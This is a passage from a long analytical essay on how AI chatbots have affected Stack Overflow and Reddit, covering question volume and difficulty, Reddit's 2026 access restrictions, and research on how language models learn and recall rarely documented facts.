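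The votes that posts received in their first five weeks hardly changed. The share of posts with negative scores didn't fall, which suggests that people weren't taking only their weak questions to ChatGPT.

Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript. The more projects used a language on GitHub, the larger the drop tended to be (a correlation of -0.45). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues thought this offered some limited hope that conversations about niche languages would continue. They also wanted research into whether the questions still being posted had become more sophisticated, which cannot be judged from votes.

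### Harder questions and rarer topics

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) made that check over a much longer period, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, ending in November 2025. Most of the analysis covers the 662,894 Stack Overflow questions about Python, the most common language on the site.

They first measured how difficult the questions were. Four trained people used a written rubric to sort 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The researchers checked an AI model against the 124 questions on which all four agreed, then used it to sort 54,600 Python questions, 30 from each day. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release. Intermediate ones fell from 53% to 35%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

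The four people agreed on only 38% of the questions, so the check that the model passed covered the clearest cases. Many of the other questions must lie near a boundary between levels. A second AI model gave similar results, but the two could share a bias. People who draft their questions with an AI assistant may also write longer and more technical descriptions of the same problem, which could make a question look more advanced. These weaknesses cast doubt on the exact percentages, but they are less likely to explain the whole shift, because it is large and the same model sorted the questions from every year.

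The second measure of difficulty, cyclomatic complexity, requires no judgment. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so straight-line code scores 1 and each condition or loop adds 1. The average score of code in Python questions was flat for a year before ChatGPT and then began to rise. Across 13 languages, the average ended 4.9% above the earlier trend. The first measure also rose, but by far more. The gap may be partly because a question can be hard for reasons its code doesn't show, such as a fault that appears on only one server.

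Han and colleagues then used the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions on each subject as a stand-in for how much a model could have learned about it. Software grouped the Python questions into 50 topics. The ten most common, which included loops and text patterns, made up about 35% of questions at the start, and the ten least common, which included testing tools and some databases, made up about 8%. After ChatGPT's release, the common topics lost share and the rare ones gained. The tags that users attach to their questions showed the same pattern. The topic analysis showed no such shift when repeated for 2019 to 2022.

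Finally, Han and colleagues combined the two measures and concluded that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in well-documented subjects. The evidence for this is weaker. Under common tags, the share of basic questions began falling 0.13 percentage points a week faster than before. The change under rare tags was similar, at 0.11 points, but was not statistically significant. Rare tags make up about 0.2% of all tag use, so each week's figure probably comes from very few questions. Easy questions may have been declining in rare subjects too, but the decline would be hard to detect.

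Kafka and PySpark, which companies use to process large amounts of data, count as rare topics here, but they are far better documented than the pivot pin under one make of lathe. Some topics were rare in 2022 only because they were new. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew almost 19-fold, from 0.008% to 0.150% of questions, so part of the gain for rare topics comes from interest in new ones.

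The study has other limits, some of which Han and colleagues point out. It covers one site and one profession, and it looks only at questions, so it doesn't show whether anyone answered the harder ones. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, but moderators could not enforce the ban perfectly. The site also introduced a staging area where reviewers check some new users' questions before publication, which may have removed some simple questions whose loss would otherwise be attributed to AI.

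Neha Sharma's working paper, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, also found that many routine coding questions seem to have moved to AI tools, while more novel ones still need people. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites Helic and Santos's *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) as showing that the remaining questions are longer and harder. The 2026 paper suggests that a smaller, more expert group might leave cleaner data for research, but would be less representative of programmers in general.

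### A larger share of a much smaller number

A topic can gain share and still lose most of its questions if the site's total falls far enough. Suppose a niche had 8% of Stack Overflow's 108,563 questions in November 2022, or about 8,685. If its share doubled to 16% by January 2026, when the total was 6,309 according to Productics, it would receive about 1,009 questions that month, a fall of 88%. With the Data Explorer's lower total of 2,910, it would receive about 466, a fall of 95%.

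No increase in the niche's share could have made up for the decline. The total in this example fell 17-fold, so the niche would need 17 times its old share to receive as many questions as before. Its old share was 8%, so even if every question on the site were about the niche, its share would have grown only 12.5-fold.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to difficulty, multiplying Han and colleagues' shares by the whole site's monthly totals. The numbers are only a rough guide because they assume that questions about other languages had the same mix of difficulty as questions about Python, which Han and colleagues did not test.

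| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 36,400 | 220 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 57,900 | 1,160 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 16,300 | 1,780 |

On these assumptions, people asked 89% fewer advanced questions at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out. Han and colleagues write that difficult questions "increase" and that less common knowledge "persists", but their evidence for both is about shares, not volume. Their own figures show that by November 2025, the total number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend, and all 30 languages had declined. Less common languages such as Prolog and Fortran declined less than Python, but niche conversations still seem less likely to carry on than they did in 2024.

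The loss of basic questions about Python probably does little direct harm to future models, which can still learn from hundreds of thousands of old questions. It may do more harm in new subjects. When a programming tool appears in 2026, beginners who get stuck usually ask a chatbot, which may work from the tool's official documentation. Public threads used to show where such documentation misled people. A private chatbot conversation leaves no public record of this, though the AI company may keep a log.

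In October 2026 the company disputed reports of the site's death. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice president of community, who says the reports confuse a change in how people get at knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. That is a fair point about the archive, which many developers still read. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 53% of respondents said they visited the site at least a few times a week, although people who answer its survey are probably keener on it than most. But an archive with few new posts goes out of date. The former contributor remembers that people often added a line under an old answer to warn users of a different version. With almost nobody posting, fewer people are likely to add such warnings for the versions released this year.

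### Why experts stop answering

Productics argues that people posted publicly on Stack Overflow because they had no private way to get an answer. This explains well why askers left, but it doesn't fit the people who answered, who already knew the solution and usually gained only reputation, thanks or satisfaction. Answerers were also a minority. In the 2025 survey, 68% of respondents said they rarely or never took part in questions and answers, so the site could lose a large part of its expertise if a few thousand regulars left.

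InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland analyzed 24,304 contributors over 17 months to study how quickly they left. Less established contributors tended to leave first, but after generative AI tools became widely available in 2022, high-reputation contributors left at an increasing rate and steadily closed the gap.

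Ching calls the proposed cause signal compression. A detailed answer used to show that its writer had spent years learning the subject. Once anyone can produce a similar-looking answer with a chatbot, readers can no longer tell who has expertise, so expertise earns less recognition, and those who invested most in learning lose the most. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* adds that expertise may move into company documents, conversations with AI assistants, and chat services such as Discord.

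Signal compression is plausible, but activity records show when people left, not why. Experts may simply have found fewer questions worth answering. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. They offer a related explanation, that an answer gets its writer less attention as fewer people use the site. One way to test signal compression against these explanations would be to compare subjects. If experts left mainly because chatbots could imitate them, they should have left faster in subjects that chatbots handle well, even where there were still plenty of questions.

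Many contributors also had grievances against the company. In 2019 it removed Monica Cellio, a longtime moderator who had questioned an unpublished code of conduct, and 20 moderators protested publicly. In May 2023 it privately told moderators to stop flagging AI-written posts, and they went on strike the next month. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* cites research by Wu and colleagues, who read 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 people. The researchers blamed it on a long decline in how the company consulted its community, with the AI policy as the final trigger.

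The company's 2024 deal with OpenAI added another grievance, and Pang and colleagues report that it led to protests over the use of members' posts. Contributors had written for other programmers and now saw the company sell access to their work. The license lets anyone copy an answer as long as they credit its author, but chatbots normally don't name the people whose posts shaped their answers. Some members also complained that moderators had deleted their answers after mistaking them for AI text.

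Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of knowledge communities online and interviewed 11. Many respondents used AI because it was convenient, although they trusted its accuracy less than a community's. They still turned to communities for complex or ambiguous questions, or when they needed an answer they could trust. That fits Han and colleagues' finding about difficulty. The most active members tended to want strict rules, labels for AI text or a complete ban, while less active ones were more willing to let communities succeed or fail on their own.

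Pang and colleagues think reciprocity, the expectation that people who receive help will later give some, keeps a community going. A chatbot breaks this exchange because the person it helps owes nothing to the people who wrote the answers it learned from. As a compromise, some interviewees suggested that people work out a problem privately with AI and then post the checked solution. Posting would still take effort and bring little reward, so it is unclear how many would do it.

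We can learn little from this evidence about the experts who left. Pang and colleagues interviewed current users and recruited survey respondents through Reddit, the Chinese question site Zhihu, a survey-exchange site and flyers at their university. A better study would ask high-reputation users why they had stopped posting.

According to the University of Florida, researchers used a natural experiment on Stack Overflow and concluded that AI can also raise participation, but that a site has to limit the mental effort it demands of contributors. The study is forthcoming in *Information Systems Research*.

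### Subjects other than programming

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network that also has smaller sites on subjects such as home improvement, car repair, bicycles and woodworking. The questions on these smaller sites are much closer to those of the lathe owners and cyclists in earlier sections. Neither del Rio-Chanona and colleagues nor Han and colleagues studied these sites.

The two mathematics sites are the exception, though they served only as a baseline for measuring Stack Overflow. Together they held about 3.8 million posts, and their activity stayed within its usual range for the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so this shows only that question sites did not all collapse at the same time.

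Craft and repair sites could have kept their questions or lost them. A chatbot can't hear an engine or feel whether a joint is loose, and many repair questions concern a single machine that few people have written about. By the pattern Han and colleagues found, people should keep asking questions like these the longest. But a small site can fall silent after losing fewer members, and someone with a leaking pipe may accept a plausible answer in ten seconds over a better one the next day. The Data Explorer also covers these sites, so anyone could run the same monthly count on them.

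## Reddit, where people kept posting but open access is ending

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, which work much like forums with volunteer moderators. They cover many subjects that Stack Overflow doesn't, such as taxes, sick pets and noisy cars. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that people kept asking for advice there at about the same rate after ChatGPT appeared (*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*). But Reddit is now closing the site to programs without a contract, and it plans to close much of it to readers without an account.

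### Advice communities compared with hobby communities

Before looking at any results, Ibrahim and Zaki sorted communities by the kind of reply that would satisfy a poster. In 26 informational communities, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and car repair, a good reply is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis, which a chatbot could supply instead. They used another 90 communities, about hobbies such as knitting, houseplants and vinyl records, for comparison because members mostly post photos, projects and general talk, which a chatbot can't easily replace.

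Like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they used difference-in-differences. Suppose posts to advice communities grew by 10% in a year while posts to hobby communities grew by 5%. Dividing 1.10 by 1.05 gives 1.048, so advice communities had about 4.8% more posts than if they had grown at the same rate as hobby communities. As with Stack Overflow, this difference measures ChatGPT's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it.

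The main comparison is between the first six months after ChatGPT's release, December 2022 to May 2023, and the same months a year earlier, which keeps seasonal swings from distorting the result. Monthly posts to informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the rise could be chance, but a fall of more than 3.4% is hard to reconcile with the data.

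Earlier studies had conflicting results. Gao and Hahn (2025) estimated a fall of 8.3% in 17 Reddit advice communities. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. Koonchanok (2026) found none in a community for students preparing for a test, where one kind of request for help became more common. Estimates of the decline on Stack Overflow range from 2.6% to 25%.

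### The same calculation at 66 earlier dates

Some of this disagreement may come from trends that began before ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki ran placebo tests, repeating their calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates, starting in January 2017. The true effect at these dates is zero, so an average estimate far from zero shows that the groups were already growing or shrinking at different rates.

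Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the calculation for 29 support communities, where people dealing with things like grief want to hear from another person, and for six curiosity communities, where people ask questions for fun. The changes below are relative to hobby communities and converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Communities | Change after ChatGPT | Average at the 66 earlier dates | Range at the earlier dates |
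|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (26) | +5.1% | -0.4% | -12.5% to +9.7% |
| Support (29) | -1.8% | +11.0% | -17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity (6) | -18.3% | -17.9% | -24.8% to -10.2% |

Curiosity communities had been losing about 18% a year relative to hobby communities for at least five years, so their fall isn't strong evidence that people took their idle questions to a chatbot. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that better search engines, or instant answers on results pages, may have drawn the questions away long before ChatGPT.

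Trends like these cast doubt on the earlier Reddit estimates. Gao and Hahn compared communities with themselves a year earlier, so a decline already under way could look like an effect of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may still have caused the 8.3% fall, but the trends on Reddit were large enough to produce it without AI.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with sites less exposed to ChatGPT over the same weeks, and checked that they had moved in parallel beforehand. This weakens, for Stack Overflow, Ibrahim and Zaki's criticism that no earlier study had compared affected communities over the same months with ones that AI can't easily replace. But the comparison sites were separate websites, so something that affected only Stack Overflow could have distorted the estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki accept that Reddit and Stack Overflow may simply differ. Stack Overflow has stricter rules, which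 give someone with a borderline question more reason to try a chatbot.

The earlier dates also provide a rough check on the main result. If ChatGPT had cut informational posts by 8.3%, those communities would have needed to gain 14.6% relative to hobby communities for other reasons to end up 5.1% ahead. They gained less than that at all 66 earlier dates. A cut of about 4% could have gone unnoticed.

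### Later years and AI-written posts

Relatively few people used ChatGPT in its first six months, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts to informational communities rose by 24% relative to hobby communities. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google had meanwhile made a licensing deal with Reddit and begun showing AI answers above its search results, and either could have changed how many people reached the site. But a large decline is hard to reconcile with these figures. If ChatGPT had reduced posts by 8.3%, other causes would have had to increase them by about a third to produce the 24% rise.

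The 24% is an average over two years, but the informational communities' lead over hobby communities peaked in early 2024 and then shrank toward zero during 2025. The data end in November 2025, so they don't cover 2026, when models were much better.

Post counts could also hold steady while people posted less, if AI-written posts made up the difference. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. AI-written text usually scores higher. Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing, especially that of non-native English speakers, so Ibrahim and Zaki compared average scores between groups and periods instead of labelling individual posts. This cancels any bias that stays the same over time.

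To turn scores into numbers of posts, the researchers had four AI models write versions of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. The AI versions scored 1.56 to 2.48 points higher than the human ones, depending on the model. Across 274,411 real posts, the average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 points relative to hobby communities. Dividing that rise by each model's gap gives 2.1 to 3.4 extra AI-written posts per hundred. An 8.3% fall in human posting would become possible again only if there were at least about 5.1 per hundred.

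The margin is narrow, since the confidence intervals for three of the four models extended above 5.1. The rise in informational communities is also odd, because average scores fell in every group. Informational communities rose only relative to hobby communities, whose scores fell further. That looks more like a change in how people write than an influx of AI text.

The evidence about answers is weaker. Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 comments with two detectors and found no extra AI text in informational communities. But neither detector could reliably recognize replies written by two of the four models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. The test also measures only differences between groups, so it would miss AI text that spread equally through all of them.

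Reddit evidently sees a problem. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, in September 2026 it stopped recommending posts from accounts that hadn't yet met its request to prove they were human. One reader, commenting on a blog post about Reddit, complains that companies now fill the site with spam so that chatbots will mention their products. A detector of AI-written text would miss such spam if a person wrote it.

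### The whittling community and other gaps

Ibrahim and Zaki excluded any community whose median month had fewer than 100 posts, or that had fewer than 50 posts in more than a tenth of months. The whittling community failed the first test, and the communities for crosswords and for questions to dentists failed the second. The rule is sensible, because a handful of posts can change the result in a tiny community. But it means the study reveals little about the smallest groups, which are most like specialist forums. The study also excludes communities in languages other than English.

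The study also doesn't show whether chatbots reduced posting about practical crafts, because it uses craft communities as a baseline. Its comparison group of 90 hobby communities includes woodworking, metalworking, vintage computing, home brewing and bicycling, whose members often know how to make or repair things. If some of them began asking chatbots instead of each other, and people in the advice communities did the same, posts would fall in both groups and the method would show no change. The monthly counts come from Arctic Shift, an independent archive of Reddit, so anyone could check whether posts in the craft communities fell below their earlier trends.

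The main count also measures posts rather than answers, so an unanswered question about a warped lathe bed adds one to the total without recording any know-how.

### From a free interface to paid contracts

Reddit's API, an interface that lets programs fetch posts as structured data, used to be free. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for access. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of how users reacted, chief executive Steve Huffman said the main reason was that AI developers had been training language models on Reddit comments without paying. Fortune (2023) reported that he promised to keep access free for researchers and people who build moderation tools.

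The charges hit apps for reading Reddit that had nothing to do with AI training. The developer of one, Apollo, estimated the fees at about $20 million a year, according to Fortune's report on the protests (2023). Many moderators closed their communities in protest, and Reddit said it would not let them stay closed indefinitely, even if it had to find new moderators. Six of the apps shut down on July 1.

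Reddit then began selling access to AI companies. Early in 2024 it signed a licensing deal with Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and later that year it signed a similar one with OpenAI (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). By July 2024 a headline in Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Reddit”* read "Only Google Can Crawl Reddit". The limits on the Internet Archive followed about a year later.

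Reddit has sued companies it accuses of taking posts without a contract. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had used members' comments to train its model Claude, Fortune reported. In October it sued SerpApi, which sells copies of search results. Such a company can supply text from Reddit posts without visiting Reddit, because Google's results contain extracts from them.

### The restrictions of 2026

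Reddit began limiting ordinary readers in 2026. In May it tested a pop-up that stopped some frequent iPhone visitors from reading further until they installed its app (Tech Newsday, *Reddit tests aggressive mobile prompt pushing iPhone users into its app*, 2026). In July it said that people would have to log in to use the old version of its site, which many long-time users prefer (Tsai, *Old Reddit Now Requires Logging In*, 2026). Reddit said this would help control automated access. It later said it would also shut out logged-in members who hadn't used the old version in the past six months.

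In late September Reddit announced that it would close two more routes to its posts. RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in a reader program, would have their last day on November 13, according to Reddit's changelog as reproduced by Releasebot. Reddit would also accept no new requests for access to its public API after October 31, start cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and end the rest of public access in March.

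Developers can rebuild their tools on Reddit's own platform, and the company has set up a $1 million program to help them, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Rijo reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (2026) that about 14,000 apps had registered by early October. Developers had already lost the ability to create their own access keys and needed Reddit's approval for each app, according to Postpone, which makes a post-scheduling tool.

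Reddit said that scrapers were using the feeds on a large scale. Open RSS's *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* accepts that automated programs abuse feeds, but argues that removing feeds won't stop the abuse. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who asks why Reddit didn't simply tighten its existing limits on feeds. He also thinks it absurd that Reddit recommends notifications on Discord, a competitor, to moderators who relied on feeds. People who follow communities they don't moderate get no replacement.

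On October 29 Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". The company plans to test this outside the United States first, before the end of the year. Fischer reports that the homepage will stay open and that people who follow a link from a search engine or a friend will still see the linked post, so the plan is less strict than the complete block on logged-out reading that some headlines suggested. Reddit hasn't decided what else logged-out readers will see. Gach (2026) writes in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* that the change will reach everyone from 2027, a date that other reports don't give.

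### Why Reddit wants readers to log in

*Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four reasons Huffman gave: logins would make the site more relevant to each user, help the advertising business, fit better with safety regulation and protect Reddit's data. On data protection, he said that the vast majority of unauthorized copying happens through pages that people can read without an account. He gave no figure, but since almost all of Reddit has been open, it would be surprising if most of the copying had happened any other way.

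A login requirement would make scraping harder, because Reddit could limit or ban individual accounts. It would not stop a scraper that registers thousands of accounts, as EN World's owner expected scrapers to do at his own login wall. The exception for linked posts may also be a weakness, since a scraper that already has a post's address might be able to pose as a visitor from a search engine.

Advertising is probably the stronger motive. Fischer reports that it brought in $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 95% of Reddit's revenue. All other revenue, including the licensing deals, came to $48 million. Logged-in members are about five times as active as other visitors, and they and app users account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its users. Even so, Reddit's shares fell by more than 25% in after-hours trading after the announcement, according to Gach.

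Falling search traffic makes open pages less valuable to Reddit. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that visits from search engines fell by an average of more than a million a week in October. Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if the decline continued. Huffman blames Google's AI answers. Southern's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (2026) quotes him on AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat instead of showing a list of links.

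The two companies had been at odds for months. In July, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the licensing deal. Later that month, Huffman told investors that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, 2026). But in September, Reddit began testing an "Ask" tab that gives its own users AI summaries of what members have written.

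Outside evidence on the effects of Google's AI summaries is mixed. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Overviews Hurting The Web Ecosystem'*, cites a Pew study that found they cut clicks to other sites by nearly half, a finding Google disputes. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), as described by Ibrahim and Zaki, found that after Google introduced AI Overviews, daily comments rose by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in the number of posts.

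These findings don't necessarily contradict Huffman. People who aren't logged in can't post, so Reddit can lose many of their visits without losing any posts, at least at first. The communities could suffer over time, because some of their future members would have first arrived from a search engine. Someone who gets an answer from Google's summary may never see the thread it came from or learn that a community exists for their make of espresso machine.

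### Who can still read the posts

Nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors were not logged in during the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026). They are the largest of the groups the plan affects.

| Reader | Early 2023 | Under Reddit's announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Almost everything, in any app | Almost everything, mainly on Reddit's own site and app |
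| Visitors without an account | Almost everything | Homepage and linked posts, the rest undecided |
| Google and OpenAI | Open pages, like anyone else | Posts supplied under contract |
| Other AI developers | Open pages and the free API | A contract, if Reddit agrees to one |
| Independent app developers | The free API | Tools on Reddit's own platform |
| Researchers | The free API | Uncertain after March 2027 |
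| Internet Archive | Most pages | Homepage only |

Members lose little access. They can stay anonymous, since Reddit won't require real names, and the app will have a mode for browsing without affecting their recommendations. But Reddit will know much more about what each person reads, which is partly why it is making the change.

The restrictions favor AI companies that can pay. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that the current contracts will continue. Google and OpenAI could therefore keep training models on new posts, while a small developer or a university building an open model could not legally do so without an agreement. The restrictions matter less for old posts, because many organizations already have copies of them.

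Huffman promised researchers free access in 2023, but the October changelog lists no exception for them when the public API closes, so it is unclear whether they will keep that access. Ibrahim and Zaki took their counts and text samples from Arctic Shift, so they never had to ask Reddit for permission. If that archive can't collect new posts after March 2027, only Reddit and its customers may be able to check whether people still ask for advice there.

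### What contributors receive

Reddit's members wrote the more than 27 billion posts and comments that the company now licenses. In return, they get free use of the site, answers, readers and votes. By using the site, they give Reddit a broad license to pass their posts on to others. The reported terms of the Google and OpenAI deals include no payment to members.

If Reddit split all its non-advertising revenue, about $192 million a year at the current rate, equally across every post and comment, each would earn its author about 0.7 cents a year. Someone who had written a thousand careful answers would get $7 a year. An AI company would presumably value an account of a rare fault more than a joke, but the reported price is a flat annual sum.

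Contributors who object can delete or overwrite what they wrote. One reader of Tsai's blog says this has ruined older threads. The loss mostly hurts people searching for help, because an AI company that collected the posts earlier may still have them.

Others may leave. Johnson, who makes software for web browsers, wrote that unless Reddit kept its feeds, he would stop using it on November 13 and would have to close the community where he answers his customers' questions. That community was probably too small for Ibrahim and Zaki to have counted.

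## Experiments on how models learn rarely documented knowledge

When a small forum closes, the effect on future models depends partly on how many other pages cover the same topics. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The paper was first released in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, so its models are long out of date, and one of its main forecasts now looks wrong. But it is still a very clear attempt to connect a model's answers to the documents it learned from.

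### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues used trivia questions with short answers, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence, since a page that names both will often say how they are connected. They found these documents with entity-linking software, which recognizes names in text and matches them to entries in a database. The software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a 128-core machine.

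The counts are rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were not useful. Simpler counts were worse predictors of accuracy. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of pages naming only the subject, or only the answer, had no relation to accuracy.

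The researchers then tested open models, whose training data anyone can inspect, on the questions. The largest, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

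To check whether obscure questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues tested people who had the relevant text in front of them. These people were most accurate on the rarest facts. This shows only that the rare questions aren't confusing in themselves, because reading a page is a different task from answering from memory.

The researchers ran a better test by removing documents from the training data. They first trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of filtered web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, though its shorter training may explain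 a small part of the drop. The two models did about equally badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

Badhe and colleagues explain why models learn rare facts poorly. Each document changes the model's parameters slightly, so a fact that appears thousands of times adjusts them thousands of times in the same direction. A fact that appears once adjusts them once, and training on later text can easily undo the change. Training also rewards predicting the most likely next word, whether or not the resulting statement is true. After "my lathe cuts a taper", advice about worn bearings is probably a safer prediction than advice about a pivot pin under one make of headstock, because many more people have written about bearings.

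### One closed forum in a small field and in a large one

BLOOM's two figures are enough for a rough calculation. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points while the number of documents grew a thousandfold, or 10 points for every tenfold increase. If n is the number of relevant documents, then

accuracy in percent ≈ 15 + 10 × log₁₀(n)

Falling from 100 documents to 10 therefore costs as much as falling from 10,000 to 1,000. Suppose a forum closes and takes 90 documents with it:

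| Field | Documents before | Documents after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 | 35% | 25% |
| Large | 10,000 | 9,910 | 55% | 54.96% |

The same 90 documents are about 250 times as valuable in the small field. By this reasoning, losing a forum about one make of lathe could matter to a model, but losing a Python forum of the same size could not.

In the retraining experiment, however, a model of 4.8 billion parameters lost little accuracy when rare documents were removed from its training data, because it had learned little from them. So the 10-point loss applies only to a model large enough to have learned something from a hundred documents. BLOOM was about 37 times the size of the retrained model. The best current models can probably learn a fact from fewer documents than BLOOM needed, which would make them more sensitive to the loss of a small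 forum.

The formula also can't predict the effect of losing the last document, because zero has no logarithm. Kandpal and colleagues excluded questions with no relevant documents, assuming that the software had missed a name. But the number of threads about the pivot pin may fall from one to zero. A model trained without that thread could still work out the answer from information about similar lathes, or it could fail completely.

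### The forecast about model size

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large models would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its size, and the points closely fit a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong question-answering system, gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size. Their introduction instead gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵), more than 5,000 times BLOOM's size.

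They didn't expect more data to help much either. Making a dataset five times larger usually brought small gains, and adding different sources seemed unpromising because the existing ones overlapped heavily. A question with many relevant documents in one web collection tended to have many in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). This is discouraging for small forums because it suggests that very different ways of collecting text end up with the same well-covered subjects.

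No one has built a model anywhere near that size, yet current models answer many obscure questions. The forecast came from extending a line almost seven powers of ten beyond the data, on the assumption that future models would differ from BLOOM only in size. Developers have since changed what models train on and for how long, and have trained them to work through a question before answering.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

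A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. Kandpal and colleagues scored only final answers, so they couldn't tell which had happened. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To test storage, they showed a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the sentence or answer a question about what came next. These conditions are close to those in which the model first encountered the fact. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the preceding text, two in the direction of the original sentence and two reversed. A model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first show, but fail when asked which band played its first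 show at that club.

Each model answered every question eight times. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model was usually right on either storage task, and as known only if it was usually right on all four recall questions. The stricter standard for recall makes the gap between stored and known facts look larger, though it is reasonable to expect someone who knows a fact to give it whichever way the question is asked.

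The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. When they could think first, by writing out intermediate steps, they still missed 11% or 12%. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and the least-viewed fifth. The last row is the storage rate multiplied by the rate of recall with thinking.

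| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read articles | Least-read articles |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |
| All facts recalled with thinking | 95% | 79% |

Most of the difference between popular and obscure facts comes from recall. The model was only 5 percentage points less likely to have stored obscure facts than popular ones, but 21 points less likely to recall them when asked.

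Part of the reason may be how software picks a model's words. Badhe and colleagues note that it usually discards the least likely options at each step, and the right word for a rare fact is often among them. Smaller models do fail to store many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but recall failures became more common.

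In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that they hadn't stored. If a developer copied a forum before it closed, later models may get steadily better at using its posts, but better recall can do very little for threads that no crawler reached.

The test covered only Wikipedia, which seriously limits what it shows about forums. Even Wikipedia's least-read articles are in nearly every training set, and many other sites copy them. A fix that one person posted in one thread is far rarer, so models have probably stored much less than 95% of such fixes. Nobody seems to have measured that share. Calderon and colleagues think their procedure might work on other collections of text, and it costs about $500 to run on a leading model.

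### When sources disagree

A repair thread usually contains several answers, and the early ones are often wrong. A model that retains only the most common answer could miss the correction. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this problem with rarely documented facts.

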